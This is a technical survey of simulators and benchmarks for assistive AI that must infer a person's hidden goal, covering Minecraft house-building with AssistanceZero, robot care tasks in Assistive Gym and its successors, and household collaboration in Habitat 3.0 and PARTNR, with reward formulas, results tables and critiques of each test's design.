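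The builder in this test can choose from a list of moves that a program has already checked against the target, so it could make progress by picking any of them without reading the messages. Nath and colleagues designed it this way so that a weak builder wouldn't hide the quality of the directors' messages. The test therefore measures how well models describe a goal, not how well they infer one. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026), which uses the same simulator, also finds that language models struggle to communicate cooperatively when the players know different things.

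Other recent building tests leave out questions or hidden goals. *MineCEraft* (2026) prompts the model to start building immediately, without asking about dimensions or location. *Collaborating Action by Action* (2025) states the task in the bots' prompts. In one example, two bots that have to build a house only need to settle the plan, and they agree that one will make the base and the other the walls.

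## The Minecraft Building Assistance Game: inferring a house from its first blocks

In the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, a person and a helper build a house together, but only the person sees the plan. They can't talk, so the helper has to work out the house from the blocks the person places and breaks, whereas IGLU's builder gets typed instructions. Earlier work had solved assistance games only when there were fewer than 20 possible goals, so Laidlaw and colleagues created this one in 2025 with about 10^400.

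### The building site

The site is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. At each step, a player can wait, move one cell, place a block or break one. Players can also give each other blocks in a version where blocks are scarce. Most actions need a location and a block type, so there are over 20,000 distinct actions. Only a few are possible at any moment, because players have a limited reach and can't, for example, break air.

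The houses come from the *CraftAssist* project, which asked people to build any house they liked. A house has to leave a one-block gap on every side, so it can measure at most 9 by 8 by 8 blocks. The researchers shrank larger houses if they were no more than twice that size. Training and testing use separate sets of houses, so a helper can't score well by memorising the training houses.

In the version with scarce blocks, a helper could be useful to almost anyone just by collecting materials. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore tested their helpers in the version where both players have unlimited blocks. A high score there is better evidence that the helper inferred the player's goal. Making everything visible in Online Watch-And-Help has the same effect.

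### How the game scores a block

The score depends on the edit distance d(s, θ), the smallest number of blocks that someone would have to place or break to turn the current structure s into the goal house θ. If s′ is the structure after both players have acted, the reward for that step is

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

A correct block therefore earns 1 point. The paper's formula swaps the two distances, which would penalise correct blocks, but the description beside it makes the intended sign clear.

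Suppose the person wants a pillar of three stone blocks, so the distance starts at 3. The person places the bottom block and the helper places the second. Each block earns the pair a point, and the distance is now 1. The helper then puts wood on top. Someone has to break the wood and place a stone, so the distance rises to 2 and the pair loses a point. Breaking the wood earns the point back, and placing the last stone earns one more, for a total of 3.

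An appendix to the paper gives a slightly different rule, under which a block of the wrong type earns 0 if the plan has another block in that cell. Placing the wood and removing it would then each earn 0, and the total would still be 3.

Under either rule, the rewards add up to the distance at the start minus the distance at the end. Any pair that finishes the pillar gets 3 points, no matter who did the work or how many mistakes they corrected. Mistakes still matter in training because they delay rewards, and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step, so a point earned 20 steps later is worth about 36% as much. The helper is therefore trained to get the house built sooner. The reward doesn't include the person's effort, which Laidlaw and colleagues measured separately by counting the blocks the person placed and broke.

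### Why the house is predictable

With 10^400 possible goals, a helper can't keep a list of houses and cross them off, as the helper in *NOPA* does with its 20 proposals. But it can use the first blocks of a house to predict the rest, only because real houses have a lot of structure. For example, if people usually build a wall from one material and the first four blocks of a 32-block wall are stone, the other 28 are probably stone too. A helper can learn such patterns from the training houses and apply them to a house it has never seen.

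How much evidence a helper needs depends on the job. Building the foundation takes little knowledge of the plan, while adding the decorations takes a lot. Jobs like the roof fall in between, because the first few blocks suggest how the rest should look. A helper can therefore do useful work before it knows the whole plan. But the score counts a foundation block the same as a decoration block, so the share of the house a helper built doesn't show how much it inferred.

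Laidlaw and colleagues' project page describes recordings from the human trial in which a trained helper uses this kind of evidence. In one, the helper digs out the blocks inside the foundation after watching a player outline it. In another, a player starts the roof and moves on to a different part of the house while the helper continues the roof.

In a third recording, the helper has built the stone walls one block too high. The player breaks one of the extra blocks, and the helper joins in removing the others. The planners in Watch-And-Help couldn't learn from a correction like this.

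Being able to break blocks gives the person more control. In the two-shape example of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, players can only add blocks. If the robot doesn't expect hints and initially gives the right shape a probability below one third, the person can't stop it from building the wrong one. Whether the person puts the next block at the side or on top, the robot fills the other place. In the Minecraft game, the person could at least break the wrong block.

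### Predicting the house and deciding what to build

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. An agent trained with PPO that could see the plan built 96% of a house in five minutes, but a helper trained the same way that couldn't see the plan built 0%. The comparison isn't exact because the first agent worked alone, but it suggests that the main difficulty was the hidden goal and not the building.

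According to the researchers, PPO had to learn to predict the house and to act on its predictions at the same time, from a very noisy reward. The reward is shared, so it depends partly on what the person does, and even a sensible guess about a block sometimes loses a point. Early in training, most of the helper's blocks are wrong, so it learns to build almost nothing.

The paper's method, AssistanceZero, separates the two problems. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by searching possible sequences of moves. This search requires the result and value of each move, which here depend on the hidden house. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network with memory to predict, from the game so far, which block belongs in each cell and what the person will do next. The search uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions and estimate their rewards. The network also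 learns to choose the actions that the search favours.

Because the reward adds up cell by cell, the search can use separate probabilities for each cell, which takes 11,000 numbers (1,100 cells times ten block types) instead of one for every possible house. Suppose the network gives an empty cell a 70% chance of being stone, 10% wood and 20% air. Under the main scoring rule, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. The expected immediate reward is positive whenever the block is more likely to be right than wrong, so the helper can start building before it is certain.

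### Results with a cloned person

The first tests used a simulated person trained by behaviour cloning. Each result is an average over 1,000 games with test houses. A helper's share of the house can be negative because wrong blocks count against it.

| Helper | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
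| PPO, without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| The same, rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| The same, with extra training in choosing block types | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero's help, the simulated person took 42 fewer actions, and the two completed more of the house. But wrong help lowers the score in this game. The worst of the other PPO variants had a share of −14.4%, and it and the simulated person completed only 62.4% of the house, less than the person completed alone.

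Memory seems to be essential to AssistanceZero. In a smaller comparison, the helper built 25.2% of the house with memory and −0.6% without it. This suggests that the helper relies on evidence gathered during the game and not just on habits that suit most houses, although removing the memory may also have made training harder. The search is needed only in training. With it turned off for testing, the helper built 27.3% of the house, so the network had learned to choose good actions by itself.

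### Simulated people who build at a realistic speed

The cloned person was too slow, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared several ways of simulating a person. They recorded five people building houses in 18 games, half played alone and half with an experienced player who couldn't see the plan. The table shows how well four of the simulations predicted what these players did, and how much of a house each could build alone. Cross-entropy measures prediction error, so lower is better.

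| Simulated person | Cross-entropy | House built after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for reward with PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Trained for reward with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Behaviour cloning with planning | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The agents trained for reward built much faster than people and predicted people's actions poorly. The clone predicted single actions well, but its small errors accumulated over a game. The best compromise was a method called piKL, which searches for actions that help complete the house but favours those to which the clone assigns a high probability. Helpers trained with piKL partners also worked best with the other simulated people.

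However, the piKL person plans as if the helper will do nothing. Like Alice in Watch-And-Help, it doesn't deliberately show the helper what to build. It also won't leave a wall unfinished for the helper to finish, as a real player might.

### Comparison with helpers that imitate

With the piKL person, the researchers compared AssistanceZero with two helpers trained by imitation. The first predicts the person's next action and takes it if confident enough, much as an autocomplete program finishes a line of code. It learned from 10,000 games played by the cloned person, with the plan removed from the data. The second started as a copy of the first and was then trained to imitate the experienced player who had helped in the recorded games.

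| Helper | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The person seems to have spent little extra effort repairing AssistanceZero's mistakes. They needed about 2.7 actions for each percentage point of the house when building alone, and about the same number per point with the helper, when they built the remaining 66.6 points in 179 actions.

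The comparison isn't entirely even, though. The second helper had only nine games of human help to imitate, while AssistanceZero practised for about 8 million steps. A helper trained on thousands of games by human experts might do much better. AssistanceZero also practised with the same simulated person it was tested with. That probably doesn't fully explain its advantage, because in most pairings with other simulated people, helpers trained this way still reduced the person's work without leaving more of the house unfinished.

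The results also don't show how close AssistanceZero is to the best possible help, because the researchers didn't test a helper that was told the goal. Such a helper would probably build far more than a quarter of the house, since an agent that knows the plan can build almost a whole house alone in five minutes. The researchers also didn't test a helper designed to do only the work that most houses need, so we can't tell how much of the 26% required inferring the particular house.

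### Goals that change during the task

The person in this game sees the whole house from the start and never changes their mind. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) argues that real requests are rarely like this. Someone might ask for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for 12, and then remember that it can't contain dairy. The paper therefore replaces the single hidden goal with a set of goals that can grow, shrink or change during a conversation. The reward is the number of current goals the helper has satisfied.

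Their program, GOOD, uses a language model to propose sets of goals, drop unlikely ones and compare the rest in pairs. In a test with 30 multiple-choice questions, the pairwise method always ranked the right answer first if it was among the candidates. Asking a model directly for the most likely candidate worked 59–63% of the time. But proposing the right goal was harder than recognising it. When the language model had to come up with the candidates itself, the pairwise method's score fell to 33%, slightly below the 37% that a model scored by simply answering the question.

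In shopping, household and coding tasks with simulated users, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat programs that didn't keep track of goals. Language models did most of the judging, but human judges ranked the methods similarly in a small check.

### Training without a known plan

AssistanceZero needs the true house during training to compute the reward and to correct the network's predictions. A simulator can provide it, but a real user usually can't give a complete plan of what they want. One possible solution is to wait until the person has finished, since the completed building shows what the goal was.

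Gensyn, a company that develops decentralised machine learning, based its open-source demonstration BlockAssist on AssistanceZero. After a person finishes building, the program trains an updated helper on a recording of the game. The announcement, *Introducing BlockAssist*, gives no results, so it isn't clear whether the helper improved. Gensyn no longer actively maintains the program.

Algorithms with theoretical guarantees don't remove the difficulty either. Those of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues run in time polynomial in the number of actions and states, and the hidden states include the person's possible goals. With 10^400 goals, even a running time proportional to the number of goals would be far too long. A practical helper has to exploit the patterns that houses share, as AssistanceZero's network does.

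### Adding conversation

Players in the Minecraft game can't ask whether a wall should be wood or stone. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adds questions to assistance games, but it assumes that the user leaves all actions in the environment to the helper. It therefore omits the shared work that distinguishes the Minecraft game from IGLU. A test with both questions and shared work would let the helper choose between asking about the wall and watching the person build a little more of it.

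Laidlaw and colleagues also suggest using assistance games to train chatbots. The person's and the chatbot's messages would be the actions, and a written description of the task would be the hidden goal. One language model would simulate the person, and another, given the task description, would evaluate the result.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained chatbots in a very similar way and found that the choice of simulated person also affects the results. They compared a language model instructed to play a user with one fine-tuned on what real users had written. In a study with 283 people, participants preferred the chatbot trained with the role-playing model to the original chatbot 51% of the time, and preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned model to the original 58% of the time.

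Using a larger role-playing model didn't help. In a separate automated test, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage was largest in open-ended tasks such as creative writing, and not significant in maths or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in maths and coding depends mostly on solving the problem, while a creative task requires keeping track of what the user wants as the conversation develops.

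### From houses to code

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a coding version in which the hidden goal is a set of tests that the finished program must pass. If the person couldn't see some of the tests either, the helper would have a reason to look for bugs the person missed.

Gensyn's *Introducing CodeAssist* describes a prototype that applies assistance games to programming exercises. A fixed language model writes the suggestions, and a smaller model learns when and how to help from the lines the user keeps, corrects or deletes. But CodeAssist sets the exercise and supplies the tests, so the desired outcome isn't hidden. The helper mainly has to learn how the person likes to work, which is closer to learning a partner's habits in Overcooked than to working out which house someone is building.

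## Assistive Gym: robots that scratch, feed, dress and bathe

Assistive Gym is a physics simulator in which a robot arm helps a person with a disability to eat, drink, wash or dress. *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram et al., 2019) introduced it so that robots could practise this work without putting anyone at risk. Because the robot has to touch the person, it can do the right job and still hurt them. The robot is told from the start what the person wants, so later researchers had to hide that information to test whether a robot could infer it.

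### Six tasks and an adjustable body

| Task | What the robot has to do |
|---|---|
| Itch scratching | Reach a random spot on the person's right arm and scratch it gently |
| Bed bathing | Wipe the right arm of a person lying in bed, which has markers every 3 cm |
| Drinking | Tip a cup of small balls, which stand in for water, into the person's mouth |
| Feeding | Bring a spoonful of small balls to the person's mouth without spilling them |
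| Dressing | Pull the sleeve of a hospital gown up the person's left arm |
| Arm manipulation | Lift an arm that hangs off the bed and lay it beside the person's body |

The simulated person has 40 movable joints and, by default, the body of an average man or woman. Researchers can change its size, weight and joint limits. At the start of each episode, the simulator gives the person one of three limitations. A tremor shakes the head or arm by up to 20 degrees, weakness leaves the joints with 25–100% of their normal strength, and stiffness leaves them with 50–100% of their normal range. In real people, the position of the shoulder affects how far the elbow can bend, so a neural network trained on recorded human movement checks each arm pose. If a pose is impossible, the simulator returns the arm to its previous position.

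Four commercial robots can perform the tasks: the PR2, Baxter, Sawyer and Jaco. The Jaco arm attaches to the wheelchair in tasks that involve one. For the other robots, the simulator tries 100 locations and picks the one from which the arm can reach the most target positions.

### An episode of scratching

An episode lasts 200 steps, or 20 simulated seconds. In the scratching task, the simulator chooses a body, a limitation and an itchy spot, then shifts the robot's tool slightly from its usual starting position. At each step, the robot receives the position and angle of its tool, the angles of its joints, the force on the tool, and the positions of the person's shoulder, elbow and wrist. It then changes its joint angles a little and receives a reward.

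The reward has two parts:

r(s) = r_R(s) + r_H(s)

The task reward, r_R, depends on the job. For scratching, the robot earns more for getting close to the itch, pressing on it with less than 10 newtons (about the weight of a litre of water) and making small scratching movements. The preference reward, r_H, subtracts points for things people are likely to dislike:

r_H(s) = −Σ αᵢ ωᵢ Cᵢ(s)

Here Cᵢ is the size of a problem, ωᵢ is its weight, and αᵢ is 1 if the problem applies to the task and 0 if it doesn't.

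| Problem | Weight |
|---|---|
| Moving the tool fast | 0.25 |
| Pressing on the person away from the target | 0.01 |
| Pressing near the target with more than 10 newtons | 0.05 |
| Spilling food or water on the person | 1 |
| Food or water entering the mouth fast | 1 |
| Clothing pressing on the body | 0.01 |
| High pressure from a large tool | 0.01 |

The project's wiki has a simplified feeding task in which the robot only has to reach the person's mouth. The task reward is minus the distance to the mouth in metres. Suppose the tool is 0.2 metres away and moving at 0.4 metres per second, while another part of the robot presses on the person's shoulder with 5 newtons. With the weights above, the reward for that step is

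−0.2 − (0.25 × 0.4) − (0.01 × 5) = −0.35

The speed penalty doesn't favour slow movement, although it is meant to represent a preference for it. Suppose the robot moves its tool 0.4 metres in a straight line to the mouth. At 0.4 metres per second, it takes 10 steps and loses 0.1 points per step for speed. At 0.1 metres per second, it takes 40 steps and loses 0.025 points per step. Either way, the speed penalty adds up to 1 point, because speed multiplied by time is the length of the path. But the slow robot loses about 8 points for its distance from the mouth along the way, and the fast one only about 2. The penalty therefore discourages unnecessary movement, while the task reward encourages the robot to hurry.

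### What the robot already knows

Every simulated person has the same preference weights, so a robot can learn them during training. Nothing a person does could reveal a different preference.

The robot also knows where the target is. Erickson and colleagues don't include the target in their list of observations, but the code in Assistive Gym's *6. Creating a New Assistive Environment* gives the robot the direction and distance from its gripper to the target. A 2022 study that builds on the simulator describes both the robot and the person as observing the target in the original version. Each task also has its own policy, so the robot never has to work out whether someone wants a drink or wants an itch scratched.

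Assistive Gym tests whether a robot can move safely and skilfully around a person's body. Like Overcooked-AI, it doesn't test goal inference. The person's limitation is hidden from the robot, so the robot may have to adjust to what they can do. But the original policies have no memory, so they can respond only to what the robot observes at that moment.

### A still person and an active one

Erickson and colleagues first trained each robot with a person who tried to hold still. They then trained a robot and an active person together, giving each its own policy but the same reward. Training lasted 50,000 episodes per policy. The researchers trained each policy three times and kept the best. The table shows how often the highest-scoring robot succeeded in 100 test episodes.

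| Task | Still person | Active person |
|---|---|---|
| Itch scratching | 54% | 68% |
| Bed bathing | 24% | 81% |
| Feeding | 88% | 99% |
| Drinking | 72% | 79% |
| Dressing | 26% | 89% |
| Arm manipulation | 8% | – |

Across the five tasks tested both with and without an active person, the active person raised success by an average of 30.4 percentage points. For example, the person learned to rotate their arm so that the Jaco could scratch underneath it. The researchers left arm manipulation out of the comparison because an active person could often lift the arm back onto the bed alone.

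Rewards rose in 16 of the 20 combinations of robot and task, but Baxter's reward for scratching fell from 225 to 83. In most tasks the best robot differed between the two columns, so the success rates being compared aren't always for the same robot.

A more serious limitation is that each robot was tested only with the simulated person it had trained with. That person had learned to move in ways that suited the robot, much as self-play partners in Overcooked-AI learn to suit each other. A real patient might hold out their arm differently, or not at all. In a later virtual-reality trial with eight people, robots did much better after researchers improved the simulated people used in training.

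### Hiding the itch

Scratching tests goal inference if the robot can't see where the itch is. *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) sets up the task this way and tests robots with people they hadn't met in training. The person can move their right arm and upper chest, and the robot has to work out from these movements where the itch is.

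They created the people and trained the robot in three steps:

1. For each of many itch positions, they trained a person and a robot together, and let both see the itch. Some people paid a higher penalty for moving, so they were less active.
2. They trained a new robot with these people but hid the itch from it. During training, the new robot received rewards and also learned to copy the robots that could see the itch.
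3. They tested the new robot with people whose itches were on a quarter of the arm area that they had left out of training.

The PALM method uses a network with memory to summarise the last four steps in four numbers. A second network has to predict the person's next movement from that summary, so the summary tends to include whatever explains how the person moves. The robot then chooses its action from the summary and its current observation.

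In a simpler test of such summaries, a robot has to push a person towards a hidden target on a flat surface, and the person pushes back at a right angle to the target's direction. When the researchers plotted the summaries for many people, the points formed a ring that matched the possible directions, although nobody had told the robot that the directions formed a circle. If training left out a quarter of the directions, the summaries for new people with those directions tended to fall in the matching gap in the ring.

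PALM can also keep learning to predict a new person's movements after it starts working with them. This takes 25 episodes, or about two and a half minutes, and requires no rewards. A real robot could do the same, because it can observe how someone moves even though it has no score for how well it scratched them.

The table compares PALM with an ordinary policy that has memory. A score of 1 would match the performance of an oracle, a robot that has the hidden information.

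| Itch positions | Ordinary policy, familiar people | Ordinary policy, new people | PALM, familiar people | PALM, new people | PALM, new people, after further learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along a line | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Across the arm | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Across the arm, with three activity levels | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

PALM did better with new people in every test, but its best score was only about half the oracle's. The task was much harder when people differed in how active they were, perhaps because a small movement could mean either that the itch was easy to reach or that the person found moving difficult.

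It isn't clear that predicting movements made PALM better. In a comparison with new people, PALM scored 0.48, 0.49 and 0.26 with that part of its training, and a similar 0.50, 0.45 and 0.25 without it. Unlike the ordinary policy, PALM also gives the robot's current observation directly to the part that chooses actions, which may explain some of its advantage.

The oracle's lead may come partly from knowing the person's habits, as well as where the itch was. In a similar bathing test, the oracle was the robot that had trained with the same person. A fairer comparison would use a robot that is told where the itch is but has never worked with that person.

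The study also doesn't test a strong goal-blind helper, such as a robot that scratches the whole arm from shoulder to wrist. It would eventually reach most itches, and the original weights deduct only 0.03 points per step for pressing on the wrong spot with 3 newtons. PALM's advantage was smaller in the bathing test, where the robot had to find a hidden 10-centimetre patch on the forearm. He and colleagues suggest that a robot could succeed just by keeping its sponge on the forearm while the person moved the patch underneath it.

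The simulated people in these tests had learned to move with a robot that was given the itch's location, so they had no reason to show where it was. Their movements revealed the location only because they turned or lifted the arm to make scratching easier. A real person would probably point or say "a bit lower", which would make the location much easier to infer.

### More realistic bodies and homes

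*RCareWorld* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2022) focuses on making the people and their homes more realistic. It uses clinical measurements to model six people with conditions such as a spinal cord injury, cerebral palsy or a stroke. Each model has separate limits for how far the person can move a joint and how far someone else can move it for them. Muscles can drive the skeleton, and the skin and flesh can give way when a robot presses on them. Soft flesh slows the simulation from 507 to 87 frames per second.

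The 16 simulated houses come in three versions, from an ordinary home to one with every available adaptation, and include equipment such as hoists and wheelchair lifts. The robots learned to feed, bathe and dress people, reposition an arm, open doors and lift a toilet lid. They succeeded 99% of the time at bathing, 92% at feeding and 65% at repositioning an arm. These figures can't be compared with Assistive Gym's because the tasks differ. Bathing, for instance, counts as a success if the sponge reaches the elbow without pressing too hard, even if it misses part of the arm.

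Ye and colleagues also used their bathing policy on a real robot. A Kinova arm wiped gel from the skin of a person lying on a bed, whose body was similar to that of one of the simulated people. The robot succeeded in four of five trials, not counting failures to detect the markers used to locate the shoulder and elbow. This is encouraging evidence that the movement can transfer to a real arm, but it comes from one person. The researchers had also marked the target and set the acceptable force for that person in advance, so the robot didn't have to infer what the person wanted.

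### Preferences that vary but aren't hidden

Assistive Gym is slow to train in, and its simulated people all have the same preferences. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a simulator that runs entirely on graphics processors. It has five tasks: scratching, feeding, bed bathing, brushing teeth and moving a weak arm. A training run of 40 million steps takes about 20 minutes, compared with more than eight hours in Assistive Gym. The simulation runs up to 412 times as fast, although that figure compares 1,024 parallel copies of Assistax with a single copy of Assistive Gym.

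People in Assistax can differ in how fast they want the tool to move, how hard it should press and how much they mind it repeatedly losing and regaining contact. The robot earns the full reward for speed or force within the person's preferred range, and less outside it:

preference reward = exp(−(x − c)² / 2w²)

where x is the actual speed or force, c is the middle of the range and w is half its width. If someone likes a force of 1.5 to 3.5 newtons, then c is 2.5 and w is 1. A force of 3.5 newtons earns the full reward of 1, but 4.5 newtons earns only 0.14. The formula also produces a sudden drop at the edge of the range, from 1 to about 0.61, so pressing very slightly too hard costs more than a third of the reward.

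The researchers trained a population of 630 simulated people per task, with different preferences and disabilities. In their hardest test, a robot trained with the five people who cared most about speed and was then tested with 625 others. It did much worse with the new people, almost entirely because it didn't satisfy their preferences. The drop in performance was considerably smaller when the robot trained with more people or with a randomly selected group.

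The robot's observations include each person's preferences, given as seven numbers, and the direction of the target, so it doesn't have to work out what the person wants. It probably failed here because it had trained with only five people and hadn't learned how to act on unfamiliar preference values. In separate tests in which the robot and person trained together, policies with memory did no better than policies without it, as one would expect if the robot didn't need to gather evidence about the goal. However, policies with memory can also be harder to train.

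Removing the seven numbers would hide the preferences, but that alone might not make a good test, because the robot would also need some evidence about them. A simulated person who dislikes a firm touch may not show it, whereas a real person might flinch, pull away or complain. Hinckeldey and colleagues tested their robots only in the simulator, which models bodies as simple rigid shapes and leaves out soft materials such as cloth.

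### New care scenes from a written request

People design each scene in these simulators by hand. *GenPHRI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates much of this work. It takes a request such as "scratch a person's right forearm" and produces a furnished room, a person in a suitable position and a robot that carries out the task.

An AI model creates the scene in four stages: the person's body and posture, their place on the furniture, the robot's position, and its movements. At each stage, another AI model checks images of the result and identifies changes to make. A third model can return the process to an earlier stage, for example to move the robot closer if it can't reach the person's leg.

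Without human intervention, the system produced 50 scenes, including massage, skin checks and hand warming. Each scene averaged about 16 rounds of criticism. In a test of one bathing request with 100 bodies, the robot could reach every planned position for all 100. Without the model that can return to earlier stages, it could do so for 57, and without any criticism, for none. Each version of the system generated only one scene for this comparison, so the exact numbers may depend partly on luck.

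Wang and colleagues then trained policies on simulated demonstrations and tested them on a real Stretch 3 robot with 12 people aged 18 to 35. The robot wiped each person's back and legs and scratched their forearm. The table shows the average percentage of target spots it reached.

| Task | Simulation | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Bathing | 86% | 80% |
| Scratching, arm still | 92% | 79% |
| Scratching, arm moved once | 92% | 63% |

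This is much broader evidence of transfer than RCareWorld's five trials. The real test was also stricter, because the tool had to touch or remove a marker, while in simulation it only had to pass within 2 centimetres. People's movement remained a problem, perhaps because the simulated people had stayed still during training. The researchers also tried running the generated bathing movements directly, using a body model fitted to a single photograph. The robot reached only 39% of the targets because it often misjudged how far away the person was.

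Participants rated how closely the robot followed the written request, with a median of 5 out of 7 for bathing and 4.25 for scratching when the arm stayed still. But the researchers wrote the requests, so these ratings don't show whether the robot did what the participants wanted. The robot scratched by making three passes from elbow to wrist, so it could relieve an itch almost anywhere along that path without locating it.

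Researchers could also use GenPHRI to test whether robots can infer a person's goal, by generating scenes for many different requests and hiding each request from the robot. The simulated people would have to move in ways that reveal what they want, though, because a robot can't tell where someone itches if they are lying still.

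## Habitat 3.0 and PARTNR: robots that are told the task

Habitat 3.0 simulates whole homes that a robot shares with a simulated person, and PARTNR is a large collection of household tasks that runs in it. In both, the robot has to fit its work around the person's, but it is given the task at the start. A robot in Habitat 3.0 is told where every object belongs, just as a robot in Assistive Gym is told where the itch is. Other researchers have since used Habitat 3.0 to study robots that have to work out what the person wants.

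### Finding and following a person

*Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023) combines furnished homes with a model of Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, and with human figures that walk, reach and carry things. Each figure has a jointed skeleton for detecting collisions and a skin for the robot's cameras to see. The researchers calculated the reaching poses in advance, so the simulation runs only slightly slower with a robot and a person (1,190 frames per second) than with two robots (1,345).

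The simpler of the two tasks is social navigation, in which the robot has to find a person walking around an unfamiliar home, then follow them at a distance of one to two metres. A policy trained by reinforcement learning found the person in 97% of episodes and followed them properly for 44% of the possible time. A handwritten program with a map of the home found the person in every episode and followed them properly for 51% of the possible time. Both collided with the person in about half of the episodes. The robot has to anticipate the person's next steps, but its job is the same wherever they are going, so the task doesn't test goal inference.

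### Two objects and an unknown plan

In social rearrangement, a robot and a person have to move two objects to new places in the home. At the start, the robot receives the coordinates of each object and its destination. It also has depth cameras and a sensor that gives the person's distance and direction. It is not told what the person is doing or intends to do.

The robot therefore faces plan uncertainty, meaning it doesn't know which object, if any, its partner will move. If both go for the same cup, one wastes a trip, but the cup belongs in the same place whoever carries it.

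Puig and colleagues trained robots with different groups of simulated people:

- One group contained a single learned partner, which trained together with the robot.
- Four groups contained partners controlled by a planner. The smallest had one partner, who always moved the same object. The group of two had a partner for each object. The group of three added someone who might move both, and the group of four added someone who moved nothing.
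- The last group contained eight learned partners, which started training from different random settings.

They then tested every robot in unfamiliar homes with ten partners drawn from all these groups. The table shows the results for four robots. Relative efficiency is the number of steps the person needs alone divided by the number the pair needs, so 200% means the robot halved the time. It equals speedup plus one.

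| Training partners | Success with training partners | Success with the ten test partners | Relative efficiency with training partners | Relative efficiency with the ten test partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One learned | 98.5% | 50.9% | 159% | 106% |
| One planner | 91.2% | 50.4% | 152% | 110% |
| Three planners | 77.8% | 71.8% | 119% | 102% |
| Eight learned | 92.2% | 48.5% | 135% | 100% |

The robot trained with one learned partner did best with that partner but succeeded only about half the time in the mixed group. Its success rate varied widely between partners, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. Robots trained with two, three or four planner partners succeeded 70–72% of the time, and their results varied much less. Training with eight learned partners didn't help, because the partners were too similar. As in Overcooked-AI, the variety of the training partners mattered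 more than their number.

The drop in success with unfamiliar partners is probably larger than the table shows because, according to Puig and colleagues, each robot had trained with about a third of the test partners. If the robot trained with one learned partner still succeeded 98.5% of the time with the partners it knew, it succeeded only about 27% of the time with the rest.

The robot trained with three planner partners seems to have needed little information about the person. Without the sensor for the person's position, its success rate in the mixed group fell only from 71.8% to 68.7%. Its success depended far more on its physical skills. In the main results, the robot had a map and could pick up and place objects instantly. When the researchers replaced these abilities with learned skills, without retraining the part of the program that chose which skill to use, the success rate fell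 to 21.4%.

The paper's printed formula for relative efficiency doesn't match its description. The formula divides the person's solo steps by the larger of the team's steps and the episode's step limit. A team can't exceed the limit, so the divisor is always the limit and the team's speed makes no difference. Suppose the limit is 1,500 steps, and the person needs 800 alone but 400 with the robot. The printed formula gives 53%, but by the paper's description, halving the steps should give 200%. Dividing solo steps by team steps gives that result.

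### How language models wrote 100,000 tasks

Chang, Chhablani and colleagues (2024), in *PARTNR*, replaced the coordinates with instructions in everyday language. PARTNR has 100,000 tasks in 60 houses, with 5,819 different objects. Both the robot and the simulated person receive the instruction. There are four types of task:

- Constraint-free tasks, such as moving all the dirty plates to the sink, let either partner do any part in any order.
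- Spatial tasks specify an arrangement, such as books next to each other on a shelf.
- Temporal tasks specify an order, such as taking the candles off the table before bringing the plates.
- Heterogeneous tasks include something the robot can't do, such as washing dishes.

A single instruction can combine the last three types. Checking it takes an average of 4.7 statements about the world.

Language models wrote most of the tasks, but people had to correct a lot of their work:

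1. A language model received a list of a house's rooms, furniture and available objects, then wrote a task and a starting arrangement.
2. The simulator rejected impossible tasks, such as clearing a living room in a house without one.
3. People edited the remaining tasks to correct and vary them, which produced 1,000 reliable examples. They had to discard or change about 90% of what the model had written freely.
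4. The model adapted these examples to other houses, for instance by changing dishes in the living room to toys in the bedroom. Only about 10% of these versions needed to be discarded or changed.

Another language model wrote a program to check each task. In one example, the instruction is to put the toys in the toy box and then set the plants on the shelf next to each other. The program checks five conditions: the toy fire engine is in the box, the toy food is in the box, the first plant is on a shelf, the second plant is on a shelf, and the plants are side by side. It also checks that the toys were put away before the plants and that everything is still in place at the end. If only the side-by-side condition is unmet, the task is 80% complete but counts as a failure.

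The instruction mentions "the shelf", but the room has two, and the program accepts either. This is fair to the robot, but it means the robot doesn't have to work out which shelf the person meant.

When the model wrote the checking programs from scratch, about half were correct. Giving it the corrected program for a similar task raised this to 92%. About 90% of the adapted instructions were also sound, so roughly 83% of the automatically generated tasks had both a sound instruction and a correct program. People then checked all 2,000 validation and test tasks, and 2,000 of the training tasks.

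### The 2024 results

Chang and colleagues used the language model Llama-3.1-70B to control both the robot and the simulated person. The model read a text description of the known rooms and objects, then chose actions such as exploring a room or picking up a cup. The table shows the effect of changing who makes the plan and how much help the simulator gives.

| Who plans | Object locations | Physical skills | Success | Steps |
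|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | Must be found | Perfect | 73% | 2,519 |
| One model controls both agents | Known | Perfect | 74% | 1,347 |
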